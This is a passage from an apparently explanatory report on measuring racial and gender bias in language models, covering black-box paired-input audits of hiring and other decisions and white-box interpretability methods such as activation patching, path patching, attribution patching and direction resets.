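| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

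The analysis reliably detects the two larger planted disparities but not the two smaller ones, and the ranking penalty in the charity benchmark was only 0.067 positions. The researchers therefore collected 12,000 more ranked places for hiring, and the combined data rule out a penalty for black names larger than 0.052 positions. In lending and triage, a penalty the size of the published one could still have gone undetected. The planted disparities also test only the statistics, not whether the models associated the names with the intended races, which the study didn't measure.

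The models easily recognized the transparent tests. When shown the earlier request again and asked to choose its purpose from a list, every model picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" every time. When asked to describe the purpose in their own words, they gave such an answer 89% of the time. They also tied all four candidates in every transparent set. They did the same in every set that differed only in hobbies or neighbourhoods, so the ties don't show that they were hiding a preference. Because identical applications deserve a tie, these sets provide no evidence for or against bias.

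When given the list, the models called 70% of the disguised sets fairness tests, but they also said this of 74% of the control sets that contained no racial contrast. They called only 2% of the disguised sets fairness tests when answering in their own words, so the list seems to have prompted the answer.

The order in which candidates were listed had a clearer effect than race, but not demonstrably a larger one. In the disguised sets, the first-listed candidate ranked 0.11 positions higher (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18). That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, but the interval for the difference between the two includes zero.

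The researchers also caught an error of their own. When they reworded the instructions, black names seemed to lose 0.32 points, but the schedule had given those names weaker applications in that part of the study. When they compared the same applications, the effect was −0.01.

### Why the audits disagree

Both studies tested Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues found a clear gap in favour of black names, while Vohra and Ravikiran found nothing that remained significant after correction. Sample size explains only part of this difference, because Vohra and Ravikiran's interval for yes-or-no decisions is narrow enough to exclude a one-point gap averaged over their five models.

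The number of different cases probably matters more. A name can only flip a decision that was already close. A set of 6,006 postings will include many close decisions, but a set of 12 applications may include hardly any. The narrow interval then describes those 12 applications well and others poorly. Ratings have less of this problem, and Qwen's ratings did favor black names slightly, by 0.03 standard deviations. If applicants' scores follow a bell curve and the model accepts the top half, a shift of that size moves about 1.2% of applicants across the cutoff. This rough estimate is close to the 1.04 points that Gao and colleagues measured, so the two studies may have detected the same small effect.

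The two teams also used different prompts and drew their names from different lists. Gao and colleagues gave the model a role and a real job posting with the firm's name, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran used a few lines of instructions. Karvonen and Marks found that realistic detail can bring out gaps. According to *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), the choice of cue can even reverse the result. On identical prompts, GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared more favourable to black users with some cues and less favourable with others.

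The group that an audit finds disadvantaged can also depend on which decision it tests. Ten of the 13 models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender favoured women for a callback, but every model that Keita and colleagues tested favoured men in its salary estimates. Keita and colleagues used older models and résumés that differed in wording as well as in name, which might explain the contrast. However, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found both patterns together in models from the GPT-4 generation, which were more likely to hire women but mostly recommended paying them less.

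Null results from medical audits can also leave room for bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) compared patients who differed only in race and sex across 24 configurations of 17 models, and none of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction. The results ruled out differences of more than one point on a ten-point pain scale, but for opioid decisions the first study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. A model can also show no gap because it is bad at the task, as when a résumé screener ignores the applicant's name along with most of the résumé. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality".

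Finally, audit results go out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) used the same prompts in September 2025 and September 2026 to have models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed in gender, origin and university. GPT-4.1, accessed under the same dated name both times, still gave more to founders from elite universities, but their advantage was about a fifth smaller in 2026. The other three models from 2025 were no longer available in the same way. A company that runs its own copy of a model can avoid this problem.

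### What a name stands for

All of these audits treat the effect of a name as evidence about the effect of race or gender, but a name can also suggest an applicant's class, education or country of birth, and "Mrs." reveals that a woman is married. Using many names per group prevents one unusual name from determining the result, but it doesn't help if the black names sound poorer on average than the white ones. To separate the effect of race from that of class, the tester needs names that people associate with the same class, or a second cue, such as a stated race, that doesn't carry the same associations.

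A deeper objection is that one can't switch a person's race and leave everything else about them the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the usual causal model of discrimination reduces race to its signs, such as skin colour or a name. If race is a social category, formed by a history of slavery, segregation and unequal opportunity, it also shapes what an applicant's other traits mean to others. Two résumés that are identical except for the name may then not be equivalent in other respects. For example, when Claude assessed Tamika Williams and Todd Baker, it treated the same government career as an asset for one and a drawback for the other.

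Hu and Kohler-Hausmann develop this into a technical problem. A causal model requires variables that can, at least in principle, be changed separately. But if a name like Jamal is part of what makes up race in a society, race and name are related like the colour red and the shade crimson, and changing one without the other makes no sense. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) also question the common practice of equating the effect of perceived race with the legal concept of disparate treatment.

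Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends the experiments by arguing that testers need only manipulate a signal of race, such as a name, and that the result is informative because employers use the name to infer race. Whether something counts as a signal of race still depends on facts about society and on moral judgement. Mossé and colleagues defend the experiments differently, putting race in one causal model and its components in another, less abstract one. Changing race then means changing some of its components, just as changing a red object to blue means changing its shade. The tester must state which components belong to race, and critics can dispute the list.

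Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, rejects an assumption that he finds on both sides, namely that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. He writes the effect on a decision-maker as

y(1, v) − y(0, v′)

where 1 and 0 are the two racial categories and v and v′ are the other traits in the two files. Setting v = v′ gives the usual experiment. Letting v and v′ follow the traits typical of each group gives another effect, which is just as causal.

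Leavitt's running example is a prosecutor deciding whether to charge someone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prosecutor charges 60% of people arrested in a poor, mostly black neighbourhood and 40% of those arrested in a rich, mostly white one, regardless of their race. Under the all-else-equal definition, which holds the neighbourhood fixed, race has no effect. But if 80% of black arrestees and 20% of white arrestees come from the poor neighbourhood, the prosecutor charges 56% of black arrestees and 44% of white arrestees. Under the within-race definition, which includes this difference in neighbourhoods, the effect is 12 percentage points. The choice of definition can change a study's conclusion. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on political candidates and found that Hispanic voters preferred a Hispanic candidate under the within-race definition but had no detectable preference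 under the all-else-equal one.

For language models, the objection doesn't undermine the measurement, because the input is text and the effect of replacing one string with another is well defined whatever race is. But the critics are right that this effect isn't automatically "the effect of race", and that finding no effect doesn't rule out discrimination. An auditor can report both the effect of changing the name alone and the effect of changing it together with the schools, neighbourhoods and affiliations that tend to go with it. Whether the second effect amounts to discrimination depends on which pathways one considers legitimate.

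### Black-box audits and white-box tests compared

A white-box test, which reads or changes a model's weights or activations, can help explain a difference that a paired-input audit finds. Suppose an audit finds that applicants gain one point when given Black-sounding names. The model might be inferring race from the name and adjusting its score, or reacting to how common the name is. A tester with internal access can help distinguish these explanations by neutralizing the model's race signal, as Karvonen and Marks did.

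Testers who examine a model's internals still need black-box results to know how much a pathway matters in practice, because a component may respond strongly to race and have no noticeable effect on who gets an interview. Some online services give outside auditors more than the final decision. They return the probabilities of the next word, which lets an auditor track changes in the decision score even when the decision stays the same. To learn how often internal or black-box tests miss a real fault, researchers need models with known faults, such as those in the AuditBench collection.

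| | Selection-rate comparison | Paired-input audit | White-box test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do groups receive different rates of favourable decisions? | How much does changing one attribute of the input change the decision? | How much of that change passes through a given component or direction? |
| Held fixed | Nothing, unless the auditor adjusts for qualifications | The rest of the prompt, the model version and its settings | The input, and everything in the model that doesn't depend on the altered signal |
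| Meaning of a null result | Rates are similar in this pool; individuals may still be treated differently | The net effect is below the detection limit for these cases, cues and formats; pathways may cancel | This signal, set to this value, carries no detectable effect; another may carry it instead |
| Access and cost | Records of decisions and group membership; cheap to calculate | Permission to send prompts; often tens or hundreds of thousands of requests | Weights or activations, hardware to run the model, specialist skill, and separate runs for each component tested |
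| Typical error | Mistaking a difference between applicants for a bias in the model, or the reverse | Changing more than the intended attribute, or generalizing from one cue or format | Disturbing more than the intended signal, or crediting one component with a joint effect |

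## How a decision is traced inside a model

A white-box test can start from the same two résumés as a paired-input audit. The tester records what the model computes for each decision, then combines parts of the two computations to find where the name affects the decision.

### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching copies an activation from the run on one input into the run on another and measures the change in the decision score. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs, which they call clean, corrupted and patched. When two names are compared, neither is really "corrupted", and the words only label the two versions. With invented scores, the procedure goes like this:

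1. Choose two matched inputs, such as one résumé under two names. The names should split into the same number of word pieces, so that every position in one run lines up with the same position in the other.
2. Run the model on the first version, save its activations and record the decision score (0.20, a narrow yes).
3. Run it on the second version and record that score (−0.08, a narrow no).
4. Run the second version again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of layer 12 at the last piece of the name, with the saved one. Let all later layers compute as usual.
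5. Record the new score (0.06) and calculate the recovered share.
6. Repeat for every other place of interest, and then for many résumés.

Recovered share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.06 + 0.08) / (0.20 + 0.08) = 50%

Copying that one activation closed half of the gap between the names. This share can fall below 0% or exceed 100%, and it becomes meaningless when the two ordinary runs score nearly the same, because the denominator is then close to zero.

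A patch can only find components that respond to whatever differs between the two inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from a sentence about the Louvre locates the components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that process the language. Swapping the name Tamika Williams for Todd Baker finds components that respond to race, gender or both. To isolate gender, the tester needs two names that suggest the same race.

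Some researchers have corrupted the input by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the key word. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar word. In a test of where GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, recalls facts, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as word swaps did. On another task, noise made an attention head seem to hurt the model's performance when it actually helps. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend word swaps.

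Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to score patches with a difference of log-probabilities, like the decision score, because a component can easily move it by a fixed amount, whereas the same contribution might raise the probability of an answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the difference can mislead when a patch only damages the model. In the hiring example, a patch that left "yes" and "no" equally likely would bring the score to 0 and count as a 29% recovery. Checking the two log-probabilities separately, as well as their difference, helps to catch this.

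### What each direction shows

The steps above copy a clean activation into the corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. If the score recovers, the activation was sufficient to restore the first decision. In noising, the tester copies a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the decision changes, the original activation was necessary to maintain it. Both methods measure Pearl's indirect effects, but they start from opposite runs and can give different results.

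Suppose the model's "yes" depends on two signals, A and B, which both change with the name:

| | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" requires both A and B | No effect | The "yes" disappears |
| Either A or B is enough | The "yes" returns | No effect |

A tester who patches in only one direction could therefore miss both signals. Both arrangements occur in real models, for example when one head depends on an earlier one or when a spare head can take over another's function.

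A tester can recover 100% of the gap without finding the whole pathway. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head carries "Nobel" to the next position, and a neuron there combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, even though the head is also necessary, because the neuron's saved value already reflects the head's output. Similarly, copying the whole final layer at the last position of a résumé prompt always recovers 100% of the gap but doesn't show where the gap arose. Testers usually begin with whole layers at each position, then move to heads and MLPs, and finally to neurons.

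### Ablation

Patching needs a matched second input, which may not exist. Ablation instead removes a component's contribution, and the result depends on what the tester replaces it with.

The simplest replacement for a component's output is zero, but that choice is arbitrary. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that later components may rely on the average output as a constant, and they found that zeros gave noisy results. They instead used the average output across a reference set, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the set needs to be chosen carefully. If every résumé in the set has a woman's name, the average still contains the model's signal for "woman". Using men's names for half the set neutralizes that signal, along with the differences in experience and education among those résumés.

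The third option, resampling, replaces the component's value with the one it takes on another input. This keeps the value within the range the component produces but also brings in information from the other input, so testers average over many draws. Noising is a special case in which the other input is the matched one.

Ablation shows that a component matters to the output, but not why. For example, removing an MLP that the model needs to read English would change its hiring decisions. Patching activations between prompts that differ only in the name gives more specific evidence, because everything the names have in common stays the same.

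### Isolating one connection

Patching one head affects every later component that reads from it, so finding the chain requires limiting the change to a single connection. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to do this. To test whether head A affects the decision through head B, the tester replaces A's output with its value from the other input, holds all other heads at their original values, and saves what B would then receive. In another run on the original input, the tester gives B that saved value and recomputes everything after it. Any change in the score is due to A's effect through B.

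"Interpretability in the Wild" used path patching to trace how GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Path patching replaces the signal that one part of a model sends to another with the signal from a different prompt, then measures how the output changes. The tracing worked backwards from the output and first identified heads that copy a name into the answer. Patching the paths into those heads then identified four others that make the first group attend less to the repeated name, John. The full circuit contains 26 heads.

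Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that give the same results when whole components are patched, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain. Component A may affect the output only through component B, or it may affect the output directly while B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. In a hiring model, the difference determines whether disabling B would remove a bias or only change its size.

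Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. The tester lists the paths that supposedly matter, feeds a different input to all the others, and measures how far the output moves:

Proportion explained = 1 − (average change with only the other paths altered) / (average change with every path altered)

One test of this method looked at induction, in which a model continues a phrase by copying what followed it earlier in the text. The standard explanation is that two attention heads work together to do this. In a small two-layer model, the paths in that explanation accounted for only 28% of the effect of the heads that do the copying. Adding paths through other heads in the first layer raised this to 49%. A plausible explanation of a pathway can therefore be correct but still leave out most of the effect.

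### Estimating thousands of patches at once

For a single pair of résumés, patching each layer at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 3,200 runs in a 32-layer model. Patching smaller components, such as individual neurons, takes far more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt.

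Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes record the activations on both inputs. The backward pass calculates the gradient, meaning how much the score would change for a tiny change in each activation. For each component:

Estimated effect = (activation in the other run − activation in this run) · gradient of the score in this run

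The gradient-based estimate of a patch's effect assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation. Suppose an activation is a single number a, which is 0.2 in the run with the first name and 0 in the run with the second, and that it contributes 0.8a − a² to the score. The gradient at 0 is 0.8, so the estimated effect is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. An actual patch would change the score by 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. The estimate is a third too high because the gradient falls as a increases.

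Errors in practice can be larger. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) reports only a weak match between estimated and measured effects (R² = 0.27) on a Python code task in a small model, with estimates about twice as large as the measured effects. Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which the method misses important components. In the first, an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one position, so a tiny change has no effect although a large one would. In the second, a component's positive and negative effects nearly cancel, so a small error in either one hides the net effect. They recommend using the estimates only to rank components, then patching the highest-ranked ones exactly.

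Several refinements make the ranking more reliable. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the layers after the patched component, and add a term for it:

Corrected estimate = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the difference between the two activations, and H contains the second derivatives of the score. In the example, H is −2, so the correction is ½ × (−2) × 0.2² = −0.04, which brings the estimate to exactly 0.12. Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate gives a warning score, here 0.25. A value near 1 means the estimate may have the wrong sign. On Llama 3.1 8B, a version that applies the correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Relevance patching, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes, instead changes the rules for calculating the gradient.

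*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses real patches to correct the estimates. Many components' errors on a prompt have the same sign, so the researchers patch a small sample exactly and shift the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to verify the largest estimates. A component's error also tends to recur on similar prompts. On a factual task, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79%.

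### From single components to circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections thought to carry out one behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents automated circuit discovery (ACDC), an algorithm that finds a circuit by removing connections that have little effect on the output. It starts at the output and tests each connection leading into it by replacing the connection's signal with its value from a corrupted input. If this increases the difference between the model's output probabilities and the original ones by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm permanently removes the connection. It then repeats the test for the components that remain connected, working back layer by layer to the input.

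GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. For this task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. The results also depended heavily on the choice of corrupted inputs and score, and in one case the order of testing mattered too.

Syed and colleagues instead score every connection by attribution patching and keep the highest-scoring ones. On three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand, this matched the known circuits better overall than ACDC, with a fraction of the computation. Running ACDC on the remaining connections improved the result further. Attribution patching can't use ACDC's usual measure, the distance between the altered and original output probabilities, because that distance is at its minimum in the unaltered model, so its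 gradient there is zero.

To check a circuit, the tester ablates everything outside it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define its faithfulness as

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the average score, and "nothing" means that every component has its average value. A faithful circuit scores close to 1. Wang and colleagues add two requirements. A circuit should be complete, so that no component used for the task lies outside it, and minimal, so that it contains nothing irrelevant. Their own 26-head circuit failed the hardest of these tests.

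### Circuits made of readable features

Even a faithful circuit may be hard to interpret, because one neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things. Marks and colleagues therefore build circuits from sparse autoencoder features. An autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where each v is a learned direction, each f is the strength of that feature (zero for most features on any given input), b is a constant and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The tester treats every feature as a component and estimates its effect by a more accurate relative of attribution patching, which averages the gradient over ten points between the two activations. The error ε stays in the circuit as a component of its own.

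In Pythia-70M, a very small model, fewer than 100 such components explained most of its ability to match verbs to subjects, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. This comparison makes the features look more efficient than they are, because an error component can contain a lot of unexplained information, and removing the errors from the model's running total severely disrupted the model. To get a circuit small enough to label by hand, with 86 components, the researchers had to accept a faithfulness of 0.21.

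Features can still be useful when the circuit is incomplete. The same researchers trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. On balanced data, its predictions matched gender 87% of the time and profession only 62%. After a person reviewed the features in its circuit and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession, the match with gender fell to 54% and the match with profession rose to 89%.

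*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, builds attribution graphs by replacing the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a "cross-layer transcoder" trained to imitate them using sparse features. Each graph shows how strongly the features active on a particular prompt affect each other and the output, after weak connections are pruned.

According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the paper, the replacement model with the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next word as the original on only 50% of prompts. To make up the difference on a given prompt, the graph includes error nodes, which have no interpretation. The original graphs also treated the real model's attention patterns as fixed. If a woman's name made a model attend more to a gap in her employment, such a graph would show the effect of the gap but not why the model attended to it more. A later article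 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, adds a way to break down attention too. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents an alternative that traces the signals behind each head's attention in a single forward pass, without a replacement model.

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Users can test one with the open-source tool *circuit-tracer* by setting features to chosen values and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced the tool, describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

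### Changing a direction

When a tester already suspects that a concept, such as the applicant's gender, affects the decision, it may be easier to work with the concept's direction in the model's activations than to search for components. A common way to find this direction is to run the same few hundred résumés through the model under women's and men's names, subtract one group's average activation from the other's, and scale the result to length 1.

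Steering adds a multiple of the direction d to the activation h:

h → h + αd

A reset sets the activation's projection on the direction, h·d, to a chosen value b:

h → h − (h·d − b)d

If h = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), the projection of h onto d is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If the midpoint between the two groups is b = 1.5, the reset subtracts 0.5d and gives (1.7, 0.6), whose projection is 1.5. The part of h at right angles to d doesn't change. Setting b to 0 removes the projection entirely, but zero isn't a neutral value here, just as it isn't in ablation. This is a reason to use the midpoint, as Karvonen and Marks did.

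A reset is a better test than steering for tracing an existing bias. Steering moves both versions of a résumé by the same amount along d, so the difference between them remains. If the score changes, that shows only that the direction can influence the decision. A reset gives both versions the same value along d, so if the gap between their scores shrinks, the difference along d was contributing to it.

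Averages may not give a clean direction, since a model can spread a concept over several dimensions. Distributed alignment search learns which ones to swap. The tester takes an activation h from one run and h′ from another, and replaces only the part of h that lies in a chosen subspace:

h → h + DDᵀ(h′ − h)

The columns of D are perpendicular vectors of length 1. If D has only one column, the swap is a reset with b equal to the other run's projection. The tester keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts D until the swaps produce the outputs that a hypothesis predicts.

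Suppose a tester hypothesizes that the subspace encodes only gender. The tester copies its values from the model's run on an engineer's résumé under the name John into the run on a nurse's résumé under the name Mary. If the hypothesis is right, the resulting score should match the score for the nurse's résumé under a man's name, which the tester can measure directly. If the swap also transfers information about the engineer's experience, the subspace is too broad. Because the search optimizes for the expected result, it may find a subspace that the model doesn't normally use, so success on the training pairs is weak evidence that the model relies on that subspace.

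### Choosing a method

Besides access to the model's activations, each method has requirements of its own.

| Method | What a positive result establishes | Further requirements | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | An activation carries a difference between two inputs that affects the decision | Matched inputs | Confirming a short list of components |
| Ablation | The component matters to the output, for whatever reason | A reference set, for averages | No matched input exists, or the tester wants to check a whole circuit |
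| Path patching | One component affects the decision through a particular connection | Separate control of each connection | The components are known but their order isn't |
| Attribution patching | Only a ranking of candidates | Gradients | There are too many components to patch |
| Automated circuit discovery | A few connections roughly reproduce a behaviour on the tested inputs | Many patched runs, or gradients | The behaviour is narrow and easy to score |
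| Feature circuits, attribution graphs | A readable hypothesis, until the tester changes the features in the original model | An autoencoder or transcoder trained for that model | Nobody knows which concepts are involved |
| Steering and resets | The decision responds to a direction (steering) or its gap depends on it (reset) | Labelled examples of the concept | The tester suspects a particular concept |
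| Distributed alignment search | A subspace carries a concept from one input to another | Gradients and many training pairs | A single direction captures the concept poorly |

### Reading a signal and testing it

Probes only read a model's activations, so they can detect a signal that the model doesn't use. Two other popular methods, attention maps and the logit lens, share this limitation. An attention map shows how much weight each head gives to each position. The logit lens converts the running total after a middle layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last, so it can show the layer at which "no" overtakes "yes".

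All three methods take little compute and often help researchers decide where to look, but attention maps can mislead even about the direction of an effect. Wang and colleagues found that of the heads that attended to the correct name, some promoted it and others suppressed it.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that information a probe can read from a model doesn't always affect the model's output. Ma and Rui had models complete rhyming couplets and tested whether probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break, before the second line began. The probes could do so in the largest models tested from three families (Qwen, Gemma and Llama). The researchers then replaced that activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost none did, although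 changing the activation at the rhyming word itself was highly effective. Those two models had the information at the line break but didn't use it. Steering produced the same pattern across all three models but needed far more data.

Ma and Rui identified the attention heads responsible for rhymes in Gemma by ranking heads by how much attention they paid from the line break to the rhyming word. Patching the top five together switched 46% of the rhymes, while patching heads one at a time had no measurable effect. Path patching, which isolated the route from the rhyming word through those five heads, switched 57%, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation.

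### Controls

Patching five heads or moving an activation along a direction disturbs the model, and any large enough disturbance may change its decisions. A sound test therefore also patches five randomly chosen heads from the same layers, or moves the activation the same distance in a random direction. If these controls change the score just as much, the original result is not evidence of an effect specific to gender. Random patching can also show what a search has missed. Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components they ranked low, and use the results to put a statistical upper limit on the size of any effect remaining among them.

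If testers select a component and measure its effect on the same inputs, they will usually overstate the effect, because the highest of 3,200 noisy estimates ranks first partly by chance. They should choose components on one set of résumés and report the effect on another, preferably with different names, jobs and wording. This can reveal that part of a circuit was specific to the original examples. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness on held-out sentences only from layer 2 onwards, because features in earlier layers mostly respond to particular words.

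Confidence intervals need to reflect how the tester collected the data. The model's computation on a given pair doesn't vary, so most of the uncertainty comes from which pairs the tester chose. Ma and Rui drew 20 completions from each of five pairs and calculated their interval by resampling whole pairs instead of treating the 100 completions as independent. Gemma's 63% rate has an interval of 48% to 78%, and individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. A sweep of 3,200 places also needs a correction for the number of tests, like the one Vohra and Ravikiran applied to their 36 contrasts.

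Finally, the tester should run the altered model on other tasks, such as general knowledge questions, to see what else has changed. The tester should also confirm that the model still prefers qualified applicants to unqualified ones, because a reset could close the gap between men and women by making the model accept everyone.

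## Bias traced inside models that judge people

The first study to trace a social bias through a language model, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), examined pronoun choice. The researchers gave GPT-2 the opening "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. These were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaced "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. The researchers expressed the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93. They measured how much of this effect passed through a given neuron by keeping "nurse" in the prompt and setting the neuron to the value it had taken in the "man" run.

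They repeated this for 169 professions in 17 sentence templates. In GPT-2 Small, changing about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them. More than half of those neurons were in the first layer or in the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model looks up for each word. A second task used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the farmer. In this task, changing 10 of the model's 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all 144. A copy of the model with random weights showed almost no effect on either task, so the effect came from training.

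The neurons' separate effects added up to only 4.0, but changing them all at once had an effect of 112. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify each other. Some of that amplification may come from measuring the effect as a ratio, because independent effects on a ratio multiply. For example, ten neurons that each raise the ratio by 60% have separate effects of 0.6, which sum to 6, but together they multiply the ratio by 110. A log scale, like that of the decision score, avoids this problem. The researchers report that their results held under other measures.

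A more serious limitation is that "man" is male by definition. A model with no stereotype about nurses would start from a ratio of 1, and replacing "nurse" with "man" could still raise it to 13. The neurons that carry the ordinary meaning of "man" would then count as carriers of bias. The experiment therefore locates where GPT-2 processes gender in general, including the stereotype.

In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) applied the same analysis to versions of GPT-2 and BERT, an older Google model, with extra training to reduce gender bias. The training changed the first two layers most. Its effect on bias depended on the measure. After GPT-2 was trained on text with the genders swapped, its score on one stereotype test fell from 56.9 to 55.0, where 50 is neutral. But its bias on one test of word associations rose from almost nothing to 0.93, a large effect.

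### Hiring gaps that appear with realistic detail

Karvonen and Marks later tested models on 111 real IT résumés, telling them in every prompt not to discriminate. When the prompts gave no details about the company, the four downloadable models treated candidates almost equally across race and gender, much as Vohra and Ravikiran found with their short prompts. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B's interview rates rose from 2 percentage points to 11. Across models and prompts, gaps reached 12 points and, wherever they appeared, favoured black over white candidates and women over men.

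Small changes to the prompt could remove a gap or bring it back. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points with Meta's description when they had to answer immediately. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. For that last test, the researchers had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

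Resetting the race and gender directions at every layer and position brought the gaps below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The researchers had found these directions using short invented scenarios that included no real résumés. The models probably used much the same signals for both sets of texts, since directions fitted to one would otherwise be unlikely to work so well on the other.

The researchers also added one line to anonymous résumés, listing membership in the alumni technology network of either a historically black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models preferred applicants from the historically black colleges, which could reflect the colleges' reputations or a guess about the applicant's race. Resetting the directions that came from names removed most of the gap, so much of the college's effect seems to pass through the same internal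 signal as a name's. Hiding applicants' names would therefore not remove this bias.

The reset lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. Setting the directions to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The reset also changed how many people the models accepted. With realistic prompts, Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Correcting bias can't explain all of this rise, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to it. If the reset closed a 12-point gap entirely by accepting more of the disfavoured group, the overall rate would rise by only 6 points. The reset must also have made the model more likely to accept applicants in general, and an employer using the reset model would interview a quarter more people.

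### Small models and a less portable race signal

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found a gap in the other direction. They invented applicants for 20 universities and 40 kinds of job, and gave each a few qualifications and a name typical of one of four racial groups. Google's Gemma 2B admitted 62% of applicants with white names and 50% of those with black names. But Meta's Llama 3.2 3B hired 83% of applicants with Asian names, 79% with Latino names, 66% with black names and 50% with white names. These figures are weak evidence of how biased small models usually are, because the researchers looked for prompts on which the models treated races differently.

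Their bias score is the standard deviation of the four yes-or-no decisions that a profile receives under names from the four groups, averaged over profiles and multiplied by 100. The score is 0 if race never matters and 50 if every profile gets two acceptances and two rejections. A model that rejects everyone also scores 0, so the acceptance rate has to be reported alongside the score. Several anti-discrimination instructions made Gemma reject every job applicant. A plain request not to discriminate raised its bias score for hiring from 8.6 to 20.3.

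To change the models' internals, Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search to find a subspace where swapping values between two applicants would have the same effect as swapping their names. At the best location, swaps produced the predicted decision about 85% of the time in Gemma and a little over 70% in Llama, against roughly 50% by chance. The researchers then gave every applicant the average value over all races in that subspace:

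| Model and task | Bias score before | Bias score after | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
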